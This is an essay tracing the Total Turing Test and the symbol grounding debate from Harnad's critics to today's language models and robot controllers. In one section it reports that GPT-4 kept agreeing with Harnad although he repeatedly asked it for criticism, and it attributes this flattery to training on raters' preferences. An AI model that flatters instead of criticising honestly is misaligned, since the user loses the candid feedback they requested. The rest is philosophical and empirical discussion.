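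### Seeing without knowing it

Hauser also disputed Harnad's claim that if Searle does the work of the robot's sensors himself, by looking at the objects, he will be seeing. Hauser replied that Searle need not be seeing, because the sensors' work is only to convert light into some other form of energy, and he could do that unconsciously. Some people with brain damage have blindsight, meaning they can correctly answer questions about things in front of them while reporting that they see nothing.

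Hauser then asked whether blindsight is real seeing. If it is, Searle in the Chinese Room may really understand Chinese without being aware of it, and his argument fails against the pen-pal test. If it isn't, a blindsighted Searle can do everything the robot does without seeing, and the argument succeeds against the robot test as well. Hauser concluded that Searle's argument defeats either both tests or neither.

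Harnad replies only that Searle's argument works against implementation-independent symbol systems, and that no such system could pass a test that requires a body. He doesn't mention blindsight, but his reply is enough to defend the robot against Searle's argument, and it would also have answered the case in which Searle's cortex is damaged. Hauser did refute the claim that Searle would have to see if he did the sensors' work, but the defense of the robot doesn't depend on that claim.

 

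Searle said of the robot's immunity to his argument, "Maybe so, but who cares?" The immunity is weak evidence that the robot has a mind. Searle cannot become a thermostat by learning a program either, and nobody takes this as a sign that thermostats have minds.

### Animals, disabled people and the value of a pass

Hauser also thought that the test excludes too many minds. People say that a dog wants to go out without asking whether it can do everything a person can. A test that requires seeing, hearing and moving could also exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. Harnad had anticipated part of this objection in 1991, when he advised modelling the normal case before its "pathologies". Hauser answered that there is hardly a normal case to model, since no one can do most of the things that people can do, and by a dog's standards every human might count as smell-impaired. He compared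 the test to Descartes's 1637 test of whether a creature could act suitably in all the situations of life, which Descartes used to deny that animals have minds. Turing, by contrast, treated a pass as strong evidence for thought and a failure as little evidence against it.

Unlike Descartes, Harnad believed that all animals with nervous tissue have minds, and he wrote in 2001 that he was a vegetarian for that reason. He allowed that each species could have its own series of tests, so that a model mouse would have to match a real mouse. This deals with animals, but it raises a difficulty about machines that Hauser had already pointed out. If failing to act like a person doesn't count against a cat having a mind, it is hard to see why it should count against a computer having one. The footnote doesn't discuss disabled people.

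Harnad had written in 1991 that he had no evidence that anyone else has a mind, yet he recommended the Total Turing Test as the best route to the physical conditions for having one. In his remaining objection, Hauser asked how one test could be better than another if neither provides evidence of a mind. Harnad replied that the robot test is better for explaining what people can do and for checking the explanation. That is a sensible answer, but it leaves out his earlier claim about the physical conditions for having a mind. Harnad added that although passing can never be positive evidence of consciousness, failing could be negative evidence.

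Hauser has the better argument here, because these two claims are inconsistent. Suppose someone gives a machine a 50 per cent chance of having a mind and a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. If a failure would lower their estimate that it has a mind to 20 per cent, a pass must raise it to 80 per cent, because the estimate before the test has to be the average of the two. So passing any test is evidence for a mind if failing it is evidence against one. Harnad could refuse to assign probabilities to minds that nobody can check, but he would then also have to give up the claim that failure is evidence against a mind.

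### The hierarchy of tests

By 2001 Harnad had arranged the tests in a series, in which each level leaves fewer possible explanations than the one below it.

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything people can do in written correspondence (the pen-pal test) |
| T3 | Everything people can do in words and with their bodies (the Total Turing Test) |
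| T4 | The same, and the internal workings of the body, though the materials may be synthetic |
| T5 | The same, and the physical make-up, down to the last electron |

The small "t" in t1 stands for "toy". There is no T1, because a machine with only a fragment of human ability is easy to tell from a person and so isn't a candidate yet. Harnad placed all the research of the time at t1. He had earlier combined neurons and molecules in a single test, the TTTT, but now separated them into T4 and T5. At T4, surgeons could swap any part between the machine and a person and it would still work. At T5, the parts are also made of the same biological molecules.

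All the full tests last a lifetime. Harnad dismissed the idea that a machine could pass T2 in an evening, or at the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs. The machine must be able to continue for as long as a person could, and with many people, since real pen-pals can do that. By this standard, the short conversational tests that language models now pass are not T2. The requirement is hard to apply because confirming this ability by observation alone would take a lifetime, so any judgment that a machine has passed must rest partly on an understanding of how it works.

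Harnad also tried to show that T2 leads naturally to T3. In his example, someone encloses a blue object with a letter and asks the pen-pal what they think of its colour. A computer without sensors could not judge the colour. But enclosing an object changes the test, which allows only words, and a blind human pen-pal could not judge the colour either.

### Nine friends

To explain why he stopped at T3, Harnad asked readers to imagine learning that nine friends they have known for forty years are all man-made. Three match people only in what they do and are quite different inside. Three more have the same internal workings as people but are made of synthetic materials. The last three are physically the same as people and differ only in which final theory of physics their designers believed. Each of the three theories accounts for all the data.

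Harnad then asked which of the nine could safely lose their civil rights. He expected the answer to be none, and concluded that differences above T3 matter as little as the disagreement between the physicists. Brain research could still help engineers build a machine that passes T3, but passing T3 would remain the criterion for success. He argued that even doctors trust signs of consciousness in the brain only because earlier patients who showed those signs recovered and reported what they had heard.

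The example shows well how little people's trust in their friends depends on anatomy, but it is a weaker argument for stopping at T3 because it rests on a question about rights. Taking rights from someone who has a mind would be a terrible mistake, so people might refuse to do it even if they had serious doubts. They would feel the same reluctance about a pen-pal of forty years who turned out to be a computer. Harnad admits in a footnote that our intuitions about such a pen-pal would conflict with Searle's argument. If he is willing to overrule the intuition for the pen-pal, he can't rely on it alone to settle the matter for the robots.

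### Simulated bodies and questions about real ones

In 1990 the computer scientist Michael Dyer suggested in *Intentionality and Computationalism* that, instead of relying on real sensors, a program could simulate a robot and the room around it and calculate what the robot's sensors would detect as it moved. He also thought that typed questions could test grounding, for example by asking someone to hold up their shirt with their chin and say how much of their stomach is showing. Harnad replied that a simulated environment can provide only simulated grounding, and that a simulated Total Turing Test is the pen-pal test again. He is right that the simulated robot has never touched a shirt. But if the simulation were accurate enough for the same program to control a real body, the robot would already be able to deal with the world and would lack only contact with it.

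Other critics disagreed about whether the test was too easy or too hard. Schweizer (1998), in *The Truly Total Turing Test*, wanted a stricter one. A kind of machine would have to show that it could create the whole setting of intelligent behaviour that individual machines otherwise borrow from people. The psychologist Robert French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that even Turing's version was too hard, because only something with a human body and a human life could pass it. An interrogator could ask whether fresh bread smells nicer than a mown lawn, or whether "Flugly" is a good name for a film star, and compare the answers with those of a large sample of people. She could also ask the candidates to press their palms together, fold down their middle fingers and try to part the others. People find that their ring fingers won't separate, but a machine without hands would need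 a detailed theory of human muscles to know this. French admitted that many intelligent people, including some from other cultures or with disabilities, would also fail. His argument supports Harnad's view that language draws on the body, but it also removes much of the reason to test the body separately.

Within a year, Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, challenged French with a program that had no body. It used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often words appeared near each other. It rated "Flugly" one out of ten as a name for a glamorous actress and ten as a name for a teddy bear, the order French had expected. French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the method on new questions. It chose "John" as the best of twenty names for a mother, and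 rated lawyers as more like telephones than sharks. They added that an interrogator could test the program beforehand and keep only the questions it got wrong. Because Turney's program only counted neighbouring words, these failures are weak evidence about what a better method could learn from the same pages.

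## Language models, robots and the return of the grounding question, 2020–2026

Language models tested two of Harnad's early claims. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. In 1991 Harnad found it "hard to imagine" that a machine could chat coherently about the objects in the world indefinitely if it had never encountered any. In a footnote to his 1990 paper, he had gone further, claiming that even the whole of Chinese literature would not teach Chinese to a learner with no first language.

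Harnad (2008) made the first claim more specific in *The Annotation Game*. He doubted that a computer, however rich its database, would even do well if a correspondent questioned it closely about the practical details of bodily experience.

### Language models take Turing's test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version of the test close to Turing's original. An interrogator exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. The interrogators were students in San Diego and paid volunteers recruited online. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

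When instructed to play a character, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games, meaning that interrogators picked it over the real person as the human. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56 per cent with the same instructions, which was not significantly different from an even split. Without them, the two models won only 36 and 38 per cent, so the instructions accounted for much of their success. The 1960s program ELIZA won 23 per cent, which shows that even a simple program can sometimes fool people in a five-minute test.

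Other researchers got mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, a language the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, and the model met the standard for passing that the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, the figures are also compatible with judges who would be right about twice as often as wrong over many more games. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. Only one of their participants mistook GPT-4 for the human. The longer conversations or the older model may explain the difference.

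None of these was the pen-pal test, which lasts a lifetime, and Harnad had already dismissed Turing's percentages as a kind of opinion poll. The results still count against what he wrote in 1991. Llama is the clearest case because this version handled only text, whereas GPT-4.5 could also process images. Llama had never encountered an object in any form, yet it talked about objects well enough to pass for someone who had. Millions of people have since had much longer conversations with such models. None of those conversations has lasted a lifetime, but it is no longer hard to imagine a system talking coherently about objects from hearsay.

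The footnote about Chinese literature is harder to judge because "learning Chinese" can mean two things. If it means learning to use the language, the models have done what Harnad called impossible. But it could also mean finding out what the words stand for, and the tests can't show whether the models have done this, since an interrogator sees only the replies.

### Harnad's explanation

Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, admitted that nobody could honestly claim to be unsurprised by ChatGPT. He wrote the paper as a conversation with GPT-4, which kept agreeing with him even though he kept asking it for criticism. He holds that the models do not understand, and that nobody knows how they do so well without understanding.

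A model that has only text can't recognise a cat or pick one up, so its word "cat" has no sensorimotor grounding. Harnad argues that it has no indirect grounding either, because a description grounds a new word only for someone who already knows what the words in the description refer to. A person can therefore learn a new word from a model, as from a dictionary, even though the word isn't grounded in the model.

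To explain the models' success, Harnad offers what he calls hunches about language itself. He thinks that a very large body of text contains regularities that steer a model towards sense:

- **Borrowed grounding.** The people who wrote the training text knew what their words referred to, and so do the people who read the model's answers.
- **Circular definitions.** Harnad bets that the small set of words that can define the rest of a dictionary would stay about as small with the far longer definitions a model can give. He doesn't spell out how this helps the model. Presumably, in so tightly connected a vocabulary, each word limits how the others can be used.
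- **Mirroring.** People both speak and understand, and they use the same words for the same things in both roles. A model learns by imitating the results.
- **Resemblance at scale.** The sentence "the cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat. But the overall pattern of what people say and never say may resemble the world in some way that shows up only across billions of sentences.
- **Category learning.** When people learn to sort things into difficult categories, members of one category come to look slightly more alike and members of different categories less alike. The same happens to a neural network's internal representations. Harnad wonders whether it also happens when a network learns categories from words alone.
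- **Laws of thought.** The linguist Noam Chomsky has suggested that nobody breaks certain rules of grammar, found in every language, because sentences that broke them would be unthinkable. Text written by people would then carry the limits of human thought with it.

At the end of the paper, Harnad adds three more. A model picks up ordinary grammar and style from examples. Descriptions pass on what other people have learned through their senses, since they include only the few features that matter. And people's conversation depends on their bodily abilities, which therefore leave traces in what they write.

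Harnad tested none of these hunches. Borrowed grounding explains why readers can make sense of the answers, but not why the answers are so often right. Resemblance at scale, the most interesting of the hunches, could explain that. But it is awkward for Harnad, because if the pattern of sentences resembles the world, text holds much more information about the world than his example of the Chinese/Chinese dictionary suggests.

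Harnad also holds that understanding is something a person feels, and that GPT-4 feels nothing. When he presented these ideas at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, its founder Yoshua Bengio replied that the models have "another kind" of understanding. Harnad had written while preparing the talk that there is no evidence of more than one kind. They disagree partly about what the word "understanding" means. If understanding has to be felt, nothing a model does could show that it understands, and Harnad's confidence that GPT-4 feels nothing again rests on the Chinese Room argument.

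### Does the Chinese Room cover a neural network?

Searle aimed his Chinese Room argument at programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and Harnad excluded neural networks from his definition of a symbol system. Language models are neural networks, so they might seem to escape both Searle's argument and the grounding problem.

Harnad wrote in another footnote to the 1990 paper that if a symbolic simulation of a network can do everything a real network can do, then networks are just a special family of symbolic programs. He added in the next footnote that simulating a thing does not give a computer that thing's properties. This matters for a network made of physical units, such as a brain. But a language model consists of arithmetic from the start, not a simulation of a physical network built beforehand, and any machine that does the same arithmetic will produce the same words.

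So implementation-independence holds, and Searle could in principle do the arithmetic himself. He noted in *Scientific American* in 1990 that one processor working step by step can carry out any computation a network does in parallel. The version of Llama that Jones and Bergen tested has 405 billion adjustable numbers and needs roughly two operations with each of them to produce a word or part of a word. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 25,000 years to produce the first one. He would presumably not understand Chinese at the end of it. The argument applies to language models as well as it ever did to anything else, but the intuition behind it is weaker, because it is much harder to be sure what such a process would or would not produce than it was with a rulebook and scratch paper.

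The grounding problem also applies to language models. In Harnad's hybrid system, a neural network was meant to connect names to the shapes that objects cast on the eye. A network that receives only words can connect them only to other words.

### Can words refer without a body?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated Harnad's position for language models, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Several philosophers have since replied that reference requires less than Harnad thinks.

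In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen start from a philosophical tradition which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, who helped found this tradition, said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he had picked it up from a community in which some people could tell the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's training text also has a history that leads back to elms, and they conclude that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer.

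Harnad's obvious answer is that Putnam could recognise trees, leaves and thousands of other things, so he borrowed only a little from other speakers. Harnad insists that not all grounding can be indirect. That is a good reply if reference is an ability, but Mandelkern and Linzen treat it as a relation that a word can have regardless of what its user can do. The difficulty for their account is that the words in a printed book also have the right history, yet nobody thinks the book refers to anything. Something about the user must therefore matter, such as an intention to use the word as other people do, and whether a model has intentions is as disputed as whether it understands.

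Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to say what that something is in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), named after the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words. On the theory they favour, an internal state is about a thing if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A state gets its function from its history, just as hearts have the function of pumping because pumping kept earlier hearts in existence. Training a model to predict the next word gives its states the function of tracking text. But developers then train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Mollo and Millière argue that where the raters reward true answers, some of the model's states acquire the function of tracking the world. They add that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

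This is a serious proposal because it explains how a model could differ from a book. Its weakness is that raters reward answers that please them as well as answers that seem true to them. Harnad complained throughout his conversation with GPT-4 about the flattery this kind of training had produced. A state that arose because it pleased raters has the function of pleasing them, and only detailed study of a particular model could show which of its states track facts.

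In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad sets a different condition for words to mean something to the model itself. The model would have to recognise and handle the things that a minimal set of its words refer to. He allows that a language model that was also an independent robot "would have a shot at it", if its abilities came close to human scale.

Luciano Floridi, who had rejected every proposed solution in earlier work with Taddeo, returned to the problem in 2025 with Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem* compares how people and models get from content to a claim that is true or false. People can check the claim against the world, whereas models work from text that people have already connected to it, and so get around the problem without solving it. Harnad could accept nearly all of this,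 since it is close to what he means by borrowed grounding.

### Finding blue after learning red

If text carries as much of the world's structure as Harnad's fourth hunch implies, a model might need only a few examples to connect its words to things. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave text-only models a few colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them, then asked the models to name the colours for other codes. They did the same with directions, showing a model what "left" meant in a small grid of typed characters and testing it on "right".

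The smaller models did badly. The largest, GPT-3, learned the examples and also got right several colours and directions that Patel and Pavlick had not shown it. Because it might have memorised colour codes from web pages, they also rotated the whole arrangement, which made memorised codes useless but kept the relations between colours. GPT-3 did much better on this than on a scrambled arrangement, which suggests that it had learned from text how colours are related.

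Someone could learn that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing which colour is which. In the experiment, Patel and Pavlick supplied the first few connections between words and codes, and the codes were themselves symbols. Harnad had argued that every category needs its own sensory learning until there are enough words to build on, but the result suggests that a learner who already knows the relations could manage with far fewer lessons.

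In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those from several language models. The models' ratings matched people's best on qualities such as how pleasant a word is, less well on how strongly it involves the senses, and least on how much it involves moving parts of the body. Models also trained on images produced ratings closer to people's on the visual questions. The models tested are now old, and later ones may do better, but Harnad would have predicted this order.

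### Photographs in the letter

In 2008 Harnad suggested that one could easily expose a pen-pal that was only a computer by repeatedly sending it family photographs. It could never comment on them, because that would require sensors, and a system with sensors would be more than a computer.

Chatbots now routinely comment on family photographs, so asking them to do so no longer exposes them. Harnad's second point doesn't quite apply to them either, because the camera has already turned the light into numbers and the model receives only those numbers. Searle could do the model's arithmetic without seeing the picture, just as he could handle the symbols from the robot's camera in his reply to the Yale critics. So reading images doesn't protect a model from the Chinese Room argument unless the camera counts as part of the system.

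Image-reading models do much better by the standard of Harnad's solution. Developers train them broadly as he proposed training his hybrid's network, though on a vast scale, and the models can pick out horses, stripes and zebras. If that was enough to ground "horse" in Harnad's hybrid, it is hard to see why it isn't enough in these models. He can still object that the models cannot handle the things they name, but his 1990 scheme left handling out.

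### Giving the model a robot

In the blog post *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad responds to a colleague who made a similar case. The colleague suggested giving a chatbot a robot body and a system that learns from video how objects behave, so that it could connect the words it already had to things in the world. Harnad replied that a robot must first learn its categories by finding out what to do with which kinds of things. Until then, a language model in its head is "as useless as a bible to a baby", though the model could later serve as a tutor. In *Language writ large*, Harnad adds that connecting a camera to a limited set of objects would produce only toy grounding in a toy world.

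Roboticists have done roughly what the colleague suggested. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind described RT-2, a robot controller made by taking a model trained on text and images from the web and training it further on recordings of a robot arm at work. Asked to pick up the extinct animal, the robot chose a toy dinosaur among other objects, although the recordings had not taught it what "extinct" meant. In tests that went beyond the recordings, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for an earlier controller without the web training.

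Harnad had challenged his colleague to explain how a language model could help a robot that had not yet grounded its words. RT-2 is at least part of an answer, because it used what it had learned from the web to guide a robot's hand to a real object. But the DeepMind team also found that the web training gave the robot no new movements. The robot could apply its skills to new things, but every skill came from recorded robot demonstrations, so in that respect Harnad was right that a robot does not learn how to move from words.

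In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled, two-armed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, using a controller of the same general kind, called π0.5. The robots worked for many minutes at a time and made plenty of mistakes. This is an advance on an arm at a table, but tidying a room is still a fragment of what people do, so it belongs at the toy level of Harnad's hierarchy.

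By December 2026 no robot had come close to passing the Total Turing Test. For years, a candidate would have to cook, mend a tap, dress a struggling child and learn a new sport about as well as an ordinary person, and talk about all of it. Language models have brought machines much closer to human performance in conversation than in physical tasks, the reverse of the order Harnad expected.

Harnad has meanwhile clarified how much of a body he thinks a mind needs. He counts Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, as indistinguishable from other people in everything that matters to the test, because touch, smell and normal movement were enough to ground her language. By contrast, the robots controlled by RT-2 and π0.5 rely on cameras and have no sense of touch in their hands.
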